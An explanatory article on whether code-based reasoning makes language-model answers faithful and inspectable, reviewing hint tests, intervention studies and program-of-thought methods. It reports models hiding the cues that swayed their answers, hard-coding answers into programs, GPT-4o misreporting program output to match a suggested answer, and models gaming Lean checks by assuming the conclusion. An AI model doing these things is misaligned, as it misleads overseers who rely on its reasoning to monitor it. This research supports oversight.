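# Do executable programs make language-model reasoning easier to inspect, and are those programs faithful?

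## What would it mean for a program to show how a model reasoned?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It usually does better on hard questions if it first writes out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some systems have the model write its working as code instead, and this code is called a program of thought. Separate software, the executor, runs the code, and the answer comes wholly or partly from the code's output. The executor is most often an ordinary Python interpreter, but it can be a logic solver or even a model imitating an interpreter.

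People read a model's written reasoning because the alternative is to interpret several billion numbers. A doctor or an engineer can look for the error in a page of English or Python. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. This use of the text assumes that the written steps are related to how the network got its answer. Code seems to make that assumption safer because a machine executes the steps, but how much safer depends on which part of the process one is asking about and what one wants from the steps.

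### Faithfulness, plausibility and inspectability

Most later work takes the terms "faithful" and "plausible" from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Written steps are faithful to the degree that they reflect the process that produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that they look right to a reader. Steps can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought the worst case might be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagined a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual grounds.

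A sum is enough to show the gap. Barez and colleagues retell an experiment in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for something near 36 plus something near 60, alongside other parts that did calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That is correct arithmetic and a teacher would accept it, but it leaves out the lookup table altogether. (The model wrote this description after the answer, so the description could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes first, and at least could.)

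Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model works, so they can only report whether it sounds right. They also wanted designers' claims that their systems are "inherently interpretable" to be verified. Attention maps, which show how heavily a network weights each word of its input, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later studies put that in doubt. The same suspicion could obviously apply to programs of thought. Because any explanation short enough to read loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg asked for degrees of faithfulness, which might differ from task to task, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

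Inspectability is separate from faithfulness. It is how well a person or an automatic checker can read, test and correct the steps. Code is inspectable almost by definition, because one can rerun it, give it other inputs or fix a line. This is useful even if the code is a poor record of what happened in the network, since people can still find and fix its bugs. But its usefulness isn't evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with those highlights, but they would learn nothing from them about how the model decided.

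### The tests of 2023

If reading cannot settle whether a chain of thought is faithful, one has to change something and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the prompt that should not affect the answer, for instance by always putting the correct multiple-choice option in the same position or by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. If the cue changes the answer, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue omits one of the answer's causes. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave the answer the cue suggested. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong options without mentioning the reordering.

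In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model's chain of thought. In one test, they cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. In another, they had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there and answer. An unchanged answer suggests that it did not depend on the text.

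The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The models' reliance on the text did not match how much the text improved their accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one point, yet only AQuA showed more reliance. On most tasks larger models relied on their text less, probably because they could answer the question without it. Lanham and colleagues caution that each test rules out only one way of being unfaithful, and that a model that does depend on its text may still leave out other things it depends on.

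If a model's answer is hard to change, the model may have settled on it before writing out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of this in five small models. They trained a simple classifier to predict each model's eventual answers to yes-or-no questions from its internal state just before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 in all but one case on three of the four tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. When the researchers pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer while the model was writing, the answer often flipped. The text sometimes changed to support the new answer; on a question about sport, for example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball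 player.

### What hint tests find in 2026

Planted cues are now called hints, and the usual score is how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. In 2025 the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve models with public parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, based on 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader criterion for what counts as a mention. The criterion matters a good deal, since one automatic judge put the overall rate at 69.7% and another procedure put it at 82.6% on the same responses. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), addresses this problem, and it seems unwise to treat any single percentage as a fixed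 property of a model.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) varied how hard the hint was to use. All eleven of their models silently followed hints that simply gave an answer, at rates 3 to 38 points above the no-hint baseline, with GPT-5.5 the highest. When using the hint required a calculation, silent following dropped to near the baseline, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. This is encouraging for learning from a model's written steps on hard problems. But several of the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, a tester cannot tell whether the hint was also missing from the full reasoning.

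### Is chain of thought an explanation at all?

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought, without further checks, is not a faithful account of how a model reasoned. To be faithful, its reasoning should be sound, the conclusion should depend on the stated steps, and the text should disclose the relevant causes. They doubt that current models can be relied on for this, partly because transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, compute along many paths at once, and when one path fails another can often take over. Text is sequential, so at best it follows one of those paths. They also point to chains of thought that contain an error and recover without comment. In one, the model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and a little later uses 13, the right value. Someone who followed the written steps literally would not have reached the model's answer.

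Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. They drew many samples for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model. This is only partly reassuring, because the chance stayed below 50% for the other two small models, extra samples hardly raised it for hints hidden in metadata, and a reader usually sees only one chain of thought.

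Their other experiment is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. The model still shifted towards the hinted answer, so the text carried the hint's influence even though nobody could have learned of the hint by reading it.

Part of this dispute is about how strictly to define "faithful". *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning rather than as a full account of its reasoning. This view suits programs fairly well, since nobody expects the record of a calculation to explain why those steps were chosen.

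### Where a program fits in

One of the AQuA problems that Lanham and colleagues used concerns an imaginary people. Of the whole population, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of the population has at least four? The options include (B) 24%, (C) 4.67% and (D) 7.2%. A model might write:

```python
owners = 30     # percent with at least one television
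share = 24      # percent of those owners with at least four
result = owners * share / 100
print(result)
```

Going from the question to a stated answer takes three steps. In the program-writing step, the model reads the question and writes these four lines. This happens inside the network, as it does when the model writes prose. In the execution step, the interpreter multiplies and prints 7.2. It can also keep an execution trace, a record of what went into each line and what came out. Anyone can repeat this step and get the same number. In the answer-reading step, either fixed code or the model itself turns 7.2 into option (D). In some methods, such as Faithful CoT, the executor's output is the answer.

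The certainty that people associate with code belongs to the execution step. When the model states the answer itself, there are two routes from question to answer:

```
question ---> program ---> output ---> answer
    |                                    ^
    |                                    |
    +------------------------------------+
```

The lower route exists because the model has seen the question and may be able to answer it without the program. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) measured both routes for chains of thought. The indirect effect is the accuracy lost when the model receives the original question with reasoning written for an altered one. The direct effect is the accuracy lost when the question changes but the reasoning stays the same. On grade-school mathematics, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0,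 so its answers depended almost entirely on the written reasoning. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 points and a direct effect of 30.0.

If the program prints 7.2 and the answer is 7.2%, the answer could have come by either route. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that agreement between steps and answer does not show that the answer relied on the steps. An intervention can separate the routes by deliberately changing one intermediate step, while keeping the question fixed, and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If `share` is set to 20, the program prints 6.0, and fixed code that reads this output gives 6% as the answer. A model that states the answer itself might write 6%, or it might work from the question and write 7.2% again.

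Lanham and colleagues report this same edit in prose. After they changed 24% to 20%, the model derived 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the answer, so the text mattered. But the choice hardly followed from the text, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A test that only counts changed answers would miss this. Somov and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using tasks in which every edit implies exactly one correct answer.

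Editing a program can't reveal why the model wrote it. Suppose the prompt mentioned a professor who favours option (B), and the model wrote a program whose third line was `result = share`. The program would run without error and print 24, and fixed code would report (B). Changing `share` to 20 would change the output to 20, just as a faithful program's output should change. The professor would appear nowhere in the code. To find that influence, one has to return to Turpin and colleagues' method and compare the programs the model writes with and without the hint.

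## How do program-of-thought methods reach an answer?

Language models often broke a word problem into the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. Late in 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by having the model write its steps as Python and leaving the calculations to an interpreter. Both mostly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without further training. The prompt included a handful of worked examples, and the model wrote a similar program for each new question.

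In PAL, each example consists of a question and a program, with no answer. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price, subtracts the product from 23 and stores the result as `answer`. For a new question, the model writes a program in this style and stops. Python then runs the program, and the final value of `answer` is PAL's answer, which is not passed back to the model.

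Program of Thoughts works the same way on most tasks. The exception is AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where a program's output may not look like any of the options. In one problem, the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times. Chen and colleagues therefore send the output back to the model along with the question, and the model picks the closest option. Because the model sees the question again at this step, it could choose an answer without relying on the program's output.

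On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% with a chain of thought in prose. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex still solved 61.2% with PAL, but only 23.1% with prose. They compared 25 of the prose answers with the answers to the original questions. The wording was nearly identical in 16 cases, so the model mostly still had the right method but could no longer do the arithmetic.

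Running the program in Python removes arithmetic errors but not mistakes in the program itself. Gao and colleagues call the answer "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. The model had given a variable the wrong value in 47%, written the wrong calculation in 33%, and done both in 15%, so all these errors arose when it wrote the program. Chen and colleagues thought the remaining 5% were actually right.

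Variable names show how much goes on when the model writes the program. They make no difference to Python, yet when Chen and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in the examples with `a`, `b` and `c`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, so the names must have helped the model write the program. Without examples to imitate, the model sometimes wrote an ordinary chain of thought in comments, which Python skips. Chen and colleagues discouraged this by making the model less likely to produce the "#" character that opens a comment.

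### One word problem, value by value

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used much the same arrangement, but their main aim was an explanation that readers could rely on, with higher accuracy as a secondary benefit. Their method, Faithful CoT, has two stages. In Translation, the model turns the question into a program with comments. In Problem Solving, a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same program, runs the program and returns the answer.

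The model translates word problems into Python. It translates some questions that combine several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water, into Datalog, a language for logical rules. It turns requests to a household robot into goals in a planning language, and a planner finds the actions. For puzzles about family relationships, the solver is a short list of rules, such as "a daughter's son is a grandson." Comments in the program break the question into numbered subquestions and list, for each one, the earlier subquestions it depends on and any supporting text or outside knowledge.

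In one of their word problems, Claire makes a three-egg omelet every morning. How many dozen eggs does she eat in four weeks? Here is the program Codex wrote, with its comments removed. The notes on the right give each variable's value and where it came from.

```python
eggs_in_dozen    = 12                                 # 12   model: general knowledge
eggs_in_omelet   = 3                                  # 3    model: from the question
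omelets_per_week = 7                                  # 7    model: general knowledge
eggs_per_week    = eggs_in_omelet * omelets_per_week  # 21   interpreter
eggs_4_weeks     = eggs_per_week * 4                  # 84   interpreter (model typed the 4)
dozens_4_weeks   = eggs_4_weeks / eggs_in_dozen       # 7.0  interpreter
answer           = dozens_4_weeks                     # 7.0  interpreter
```

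The interpreter computed 21, 84 and 7.0, and the scoring code rounds 7.0 to 7. The model wrote every formula and supplied the numbers 12, 3, 7 and 4. If it had written 10 for the eggs in a dozen, Python would have returned 8.4 with no error message.

Codex also answered this question in prose. It correctly worked out 21 eggs a week and 84 in four weeks, then gave 84 as the answer without converting to dozens. So in this case Python had no arithmetic to rescue. The program was better because it included a step that the prose left out, and the model had written that step. (Lyu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate their method, so it says little about how often this happens.)

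On factual questions, the values the model writes into a program can matter more than what the interpreter does with them. In *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) have the model write a Python program that imports libraries, lists the relevant facts, defines a function that works on them, and prints the answer as a sentence. On six mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-4 averaged 91.6% with these programs and 57.2% with prose, using similarly general prompts for both.

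In the paper's main example, GPT-4 was asked to find the US presidents elected after 1950 who were born on a Monday. It supplied the birth dates and term start dates from memory, and Python worked out the weekdays. The program printed Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, which the paper presents as the correct answer. But Ford was never elected president. He took office when Nixon resigned, and the program included him because its function checks the year a term began, not whether the president was elected. Python ran the program correctly, and anyone who reads the function can find the mistake, so the program's reasoning can be inspected. The paper calls such programs interpretable because they outline "the exact reasoning process followed by the program interpreter", a careful wording that does not cover GPT-4's reasoning.

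### Accuracy with and without the solver

With Codex, Faithful CoT beat three other prompting methods on eight of ten datasets. Lyu and colleagues removed the solver on four of the datasets to find out how much it contributed. The model still wrote the program but then had to state the answer itself.

| Accuracy (%) | Prose chain of thought | Faithful CoT | Faithful CoT without solver |
|---|---|---|---|
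| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3 | 72.3 | 21.5 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5 | 58.9 | 40.9 |
| SayCan (robot plans) | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.3 |

On GSM8K, the model without a solver did far worse than when it reasoned in prose, and barely better than the 19.6% it got with no written steps. Gao and colleagues found the same thing when they made Codex "execute" its own PAL programs, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. This is probably because a program puts off all the calculation, so a model without a solver has to do it all at once when it states the answer. In prose, the model writes down 21 and can then use it to get 84, but in the program it writes `eggs_in_omelet * omelets_per_week`, and no number appears until an interpreter runs the line.

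SayCan is different because each action in the plan corresponds directly to part of the program, which leaves little to compute. The one-point improvement on SayCan is one question out of 103.

Faithful CoT scored 63.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend mainly on general knowledge, while the prose version scored 72.5%. Lyu and colleagues looked at the questions that only the prose version got right and attributed 29% of Faithful CoT's errors on them to faulty syntax, since Codex had probably seen little Datalog in training.

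These results are now dated, since OpenAI withdrew Codex in March 2023. With GPT-4, Faithful CoT reached 95.0% on GSM8K, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the program. Lyu and colleagues measured 64.9% for GPT-4 with a prose chain of thought, while Chen and colleagues list 92.0% for the same model and dataset. The program added about 30 points over the first baseline but only 3 over the second.

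### When the model imitates the interpreter

Some steps are very hard to write in Python. One of the PAL examples asks how many vegetables are in a list that also contains a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program lists only the five kinds of vegetable with their quantities and adds them up. A model that imitates this example separates the vegetables from the other items inside the network, before Python runs, and the program records only the result.

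*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) puts each such judgement on a separate line of code. In its version of the task, the model must count the fruits in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model writes a loop that calls `is_fruit(object)` on each item, although nobody has defined that function. Python runs every line it can. When a line fails, the software gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and the model writes what the values should be after that line. Python then continues from there. The final answer is the value of the variable `answer`, but if the run fails and cannot continue, the model states an answer itself.

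The program returns 7, so the model must have supplied `False` for the pepper, which a botanist would count as a fruit. A PAL program would leave the pepper off the list. Here the execution trace has an entry for it, so a reader who disagrees can change that value and rerun the rest of the program. But the entry records only what the model returned, and the model had the whole question as input when it produced that value.

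On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 84% with Chain of Code and 72% with reasoning in prose. It scored 48% with Python alone, because programs failed on almost all the tasks that needed judgements about language. When the model simulated every line instead of running the program, it scored 57%, or 63% if it also wrote out the variables' values as it went. That six-point difference fits the explanation for the missing solver, that a model does better when the intermediate numbers are written out.

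*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) answers questions without an interpreter. The model first writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules and running it means searching for a way to satisfy a query. The model then writes an imitation of the log that such a search would produce, including dead ends, and states the answer. Each step takes as input the question and everything the model has written so far. Because the program doesn't have to run, the method helps with questions that are hard to capture in exact rules, such as whether all parts of an aloe vera plant taste good.

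FLARE includes its own measure of faithfulness. Arakelyan and colleagues ran the programs in a real Prolog engine afterwards and discarded those that failed, about a third on average. They then compared each real search log with the model's imitation, using a standard score for text overlap. A high score means that the model imitated Prolog well, but not that the answer depended on the imitated log, because the comparison involves no intervention on the log and doesn't include the answer.

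More accurate models tended to have higher scores, but a perfect score isn't obviously desirable. When the programs did run, they gave the right answer only 47% of the time. A perfect imitation of Prolog would give the same results as running the program, mistakes included. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that a model should stay close to its program while keeping some freedom to reason more loosely. That freedom may well help accuracy, but someone who reads only the Prolog program won't see where the model departed from it. (The imitated log may show it. Arakelyan and colleagues search the log for facts that are not in the program, and count them as hallucinations unless the model inferred them during the search.)

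With GPT-3.5, FLARE scored 65.5% on StrategyQA and Faithful CoT scored 51.5%. Some other comparisons are less informative. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, Faithful CoT scored zero on GSM8K, apparently because the model couldn't reliably write programs in the required format. FLARE scored 72.7% with the same model and benchmark, but reasoning in ordinary prose scored 85.2%.

### Agents that think, run code and think again

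All these methods go through the program once, from top to bottom. Newer systems let the model run some code, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CodeAdapt, in which the model writes messages that can mix prose and Python. Software runs the code, keeps the variables for later and sends back the output and how much time and text the model has left. A program of thought would be a single round of this process. CodeAdapt repeats it until the model returns an answer or reaches ten steps, four minutes of computing or 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models write).

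CodeAdapt has the model attempt five practice problems before each kind of task. It then tests which of the model's solutions help most with the other practice problems and puts two of them in the prompt as examples. With CodeAdapt, DeepSeek V3 averaged 67.2% on eight tasks, up from 39.6% on its own. DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 by training it to reason at length in prose, averaged 54.7%. V3 with CodeAdapt scored higher than R1 on Collie, where the model has to write text under strict constraints (77.9% against 41.0%), but lower on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition (40.0% against 70.6%).

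Collie also shows how the role of code has changed. In one problem, the model had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. It drafted the paragraph, wrote code to check the endings, found a mistake, corrected the draft and returned it. The model composed the sentences itself and used Python only to check them against the constraints, so the program doesn't show how it composed them. In Claire's problem, by contrast, a reader can trace the number 7 back through every line of the program.

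Coding assistants such as Claude Code work in a similar loop on a larger scale. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes agents that write tests, temporary tools and reusable functions, run them, read the errors and revise. The record of such a run is much more detailed than a single program, but it is harder to use as an explanation because it may contain several programs, some of them abandoned, and the model can draw on any of their outputs, or none, when it states its conclusion. The survey treats code as something people can inspect and check by machine, and states that a model's internal reasoning is not code.

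### What "faithful by construction" claims

In a preprint from February 2023, Lyu and colleagues called Faithful CoT a "faithful-by-construction" method because the answer "is the result of deterministically executing the reasoning chain". In the later version, they wrote that the reasoning chain, meaning the program and its comments, is "guaranteed to provide a faithful explanation of how the final answer is produced". They added that this does not guarantee correctness. For example, a program that wrongly assumed ten eggs in a dozen would still faithfully explain how it reached its answer of 8.4.

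The model writes the program in every method, but not all of the methods then use a deterministic solver whose output is the answer. The argument holds only for those that do.

| Method | What runs the program | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Python | The program's output |
| Program of Thoughts | Python | The program's output, or the model on AQuA |
| Faithful CoT | Python or another deterministic solver | The solver's output |
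| Natural language embedded programs | Python | The sentence the program prints |
| Chain of Code | Python, with the model filling in for lines that fail | The value of `answer`, or the model if the run breaks down |
| FLARE | The model, imitating Prolog | The model |
| CodeAdapt | Python, over several turns | The model |

Lyu and colleagues limit their claim to the Problem Solving stage. They say in a footnote that they don't claim the Translation stage is interpretable, and they list among their limitations that it is "still opaque". For Claire's omelets, the guarantee therefore covers the calculation of 7 from 12, 3, 7 and 4, but not how Codex came to write those numbers and formulas.

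Lyu and colleagues include comments in the programs so that people who can't program can follow the reasoning, but the solver runs only the code, and in the main experiments nothing ensures that the comments match it. A comment can mark a subquestion as dependent on step 4 while the code below it uses a variable from step 1. On five sets of word problems, they estimate that between 1.0% and 8.9% of the outputs broke at least one of three rules about these dependencies. When they enforced all three rules, accuracy fell on every set, by up to 5.9 points.

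## Does running the program guarantee that it explains the answer?

When fixed code copies a program's output into the answer, we know without running an experiment that the program caused the answer, because the software has no other way to get one. Reasoning written in prose doesn't give this assurance, since a model can write any answer after it.

This part of the "faithful by construction" argument is right, and it is still made. In 2026 Young credited Faithful CoT with "verifiable faithfulness by construction". In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into symbols and a deterministic solver works on them. The paper calls the reasoning "guaranteed to be faithful" provided that the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition is a little odd, because a program can show exactly how it got its answer even when the formulation is wrong, as Claire's omelet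 program would with ten eggs in a dozen. A correct formulation ensures that the solver worked on the problem the user asked about.

*Moxia* (2026) describes a stricter system for mathematics. Routines called handlers solve the problem and record each transformation as they perform it. Separate software then turns the record into prose. That software has no access to the problem and contains no language model, so it can't add a step that the handler didn't perform. In one counting problem, the language model supplied only the values n=7 and k=3. Using handlers nearly removes the program-writing step, but presumably only for the kinds of problem that somebody has built a handler for.

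In most program-of-thought methods the language model writes the whole program, and the guarantee starts only when the program is finished. For the television problem, a model could write either of these:

```python
# Program 1
owners = 30
share = 24
print(owners * share / 100)

# Program 2
print(7.2)
```

Both programs print 7.2, and fixed code reports option (D) for both, so both caused the answer. Intervening doesn't distinguish them either, because changing a number in either program changes the answer as it should. But Program 2 gives a reader nothing to check except the answer. Program 1 still works if `share` is 20, while Program 2 has no place for that value. Whatever reasoning produced the 7.2 in Program 2 happened in the network, before Python started.

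### How often the program does no work

Programs like the second one are common. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, ran Program of Thoughts on 30 sets of questions, most of them from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard. They used a language model to pick out the tasks that a real program could solve. Even on those, more than half of the programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote had the answer hard-coded. (They describe the method as working without examples to imitate, so the figure may not carry over to PAL or Faithful CoT, whose prompts contain worked programs.)

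In one case, the model had to count the large things in a picture that were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. Its program sets two counts to zero, includes reasoning about the picture only in comments, and then sets the counts to 2 and 1. The output is 3, but the right answer is 1. The comments list the same blue sphere in both groups, which was enough to get the right answer, but the program evidently added the two counts instead of counting the objects in both groups.

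The share of programs that do meaningful computation varies enormously by task, and accuracy is a poor guide to it. None of Gemini's programs did any meaningful computation on CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships. Yet it scored 58.8% with programs and 55.6% with prose, so someone who saw only the scores might well conclude that the programs helped. On an object-counting task, 98.1% of its programs did meaningful computation, but it scored lower with programs (11.9%) than with prose (14.4%).

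A program can also pass the whole question to another model and do none of the work itself. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Codex to write programs that break a claim into parts. The programs call `Question` to look up a fact and `Verify` to check a simple claim, and a smaller language model, FLAN-T5, carries out both. To check whether James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, a program verifies Cameron's birthplace, looks up who directed the film, verifies that person's birthplace and combines the results.

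For a claim about two works by Richard Strauss, however, Codex wrote a program that passes the entire claim to `Verify` and returns the result. For a claim about two films, it split the text at the full stop, so that one call to `Verify` received only "The musical film based on coach Herman Boone, did not." Pan and colleagues call both programs trivial. They ran without error, and their output was the system's answer, but nearly all the reasoning happened inside FLAN-T5. (Some visual programs hand a whole question to one image model in the same way.)

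Pan and colleagues examined 300 claims that the system got wrong and found a faulty program structure in 19% of those that needed two facts and 57% of those that needed four. These figures include trivial programs, for which they give no separate rate. When the structure is sound, splitting up the claim seems to help. With the correct evidence and one program per claim, the system scored 65.7 on four-fact claims, against 58.1 for FLAN-T5 alone, but the difference on two-fact claims was only 0.4 points. The best version takes a majority vote over five programs, so someone who inspects one program sees only one of the five votes.

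### Requiring the program to use its input

Stein and colleagues built PIPS (per-instance program synthesis) to prevent hard-coding. The model first estimates, on ten criteria, how likely code is to work for the question, and the system uses these estimates to choose between code and prose. If it chooses code, the model extracts the relevant facts into a structured list and writes a function that takes the list as input. A language model and an interpreter together then check the function. One of the eight checks is whether the code uses the input to compute the answer. If the function fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

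With Gemini, PIPS produced up to 75.6% fewer trivial programs on questions suited to code, though Stein and colleagues measured this with much the same criteria that PIPS uses to reject programs. Average accuracy over all 30 sets rose from 11.5% to 20.1%, using the harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Little of this gain seems to come from replacing hard-coded answers, which were often no worse than the computed ones. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the 1,138 questions where PIPS replaced them, compared with 20 points on the 200 questions where it fixed a syntax error.

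For the question about the cyan object and the brown ball, PIPS listed five objects with their colours, sizes and positions. Its program looped through them and correctly returned 1. The program used the x-coordinate to test for "in front" and "behind". That coordinate normally runs from left to right, so the right answer may have been luck, but a reader can at least see the test and object to it.

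In another, more troubling example from the paper, the question is what colour a tiny shiny object is. The object is behind a big ball, and the ball is to the right of a big metallic thing that is behind a big brown cube. PIPS's program returned "brown", which is correct. But the program searches for a big red cube where the question has only "big metallic thing", and for a small metal sphere where it has "tiny shiny object". The model must have matched these descriptions to particular objects before it wrote those lines. For the big ball, the program picks the one nearest to the red cube. That ball is at position 1.5 and the cube is at 5.0, although the ball should be to the cube's right.

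This program doesn't carry out the search that the question describes, though it does take an input, filter it in four steps and compute a colour. Most readers would probably accept it at a glance. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that turning the question into structured input "still lacks faithfulness guarantees". A model that had already reached an answer could list the objects in a way that produces it, and the program would still pass the check for using its input.

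### Had the model already settled on an answer?

Several recent experiments, including one by Cox and colleagues, have found signs of an answer inside a network before the model writes any reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats this as established. It also cites work closer to programs, in which Esakkiraja and colleagues used a model's internal state to predict, before it had written anything, whether it would call a tool. They reversed some of those decisions by altering the state.

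The experiments on answers used prose, so they don't show how often a model settles on an answer before it writes a program. Cox and colleagues think their classifier detects concepts related to the question that are enough, in context, to determine the answer, rather than a stored answer itself. Something similar may have happened with the red cube, where the model apparently identified an object before writing code to find it.

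For hard arithmetic, there is good reason to think the model writes the program before it has the answer. Codex solved far more GSM8K problems with Faithful CoT than with no written steps. The gap is large enough that, on at least half of all the problems, its program must have found a right answer that Codex couldn't have given directly. This argument weakens as models improve, because a model that can do the arithmetic without Python could also write a program to match its answer.

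### Suggesting a wrong answer to GPT-4o

If a model can write a program to fit an answer, a user who suggests a wrong answer might get a program that supports it. A small experiment tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 500 multiple-choice questions from MATH, a set of competition math problems. GPT-4o answered the questions both in prose and by writing and running Python. Following Turpin and colleagues, the researchers asked each question with and without a suggested answer in the prompt.

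| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | No suggestion | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 88.2 | 83.0 |
| Python | 95.8 | 90.7 |

Python made GPT-4o more accurate but did not protect it from the suggested answer, which lowered its accuracy by about five points with or without Python. In the more common kind of failure, the code was right and GPT-4o misreported its output. One problem asked for the chance of picking at least two of a class's top three geography students when choosing four of its 28 students at random. The program correctly printed about 0.0452, which is 37/819. GPT-4o reported that this equalled the suggested answer, 51/3448, which is actually about 0.0148.

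Fixed code would have prevented this mistake by choosing the option closest to 0.0452, but it would not have helped when the program itself was wrong. In one example, three red and three blue lamps are placed in a random row, and three of the six are switched on at random. The task is to find the probability that the leftmost lamp and the leftmost lit lamp are both red. The answer is 7/20, which accounts for the chance that they are the same lamp. GPT-4o's program solved a different problem and returned 0.5, which matched the suggested 1/2. The researchers explain that it treated the two events as independent, but that alone would give 1/4, so something else must have gone wrong as well.

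The guarantee holds for the lamp program, whose output became the answer. A reader could find the error in the code but couldn't tell from it that a user had suggested 1/2. The suggestion may not have caused the error, since GPT-4o got 4.2% of the questions wrong in Python without any suggestion.

This evidence is weak because the model is old, five points is about 25 questions, and the researchers describe only a few cases, with just one program that produced the suggested answer. The small effect may also be partly due to the questions, since the older GPT-3.5 fell only from 55% to 50% on them, far less than on Turpin and colleagues' tasks. The experiment does show that both failures can happen, and that only one of them depends on letting the model state the answer.

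### Proofs that assume their conclusion

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests newer models more directly. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were given 303 logic problems to settle in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. The model writes the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then proves the theorem from the axioms. Lean checks the proof but not whether the axioms match the English premises. A model could therefore add the conclusion as an axiom, just as a program could use `print(7.2)` to output an answer without calculating it.

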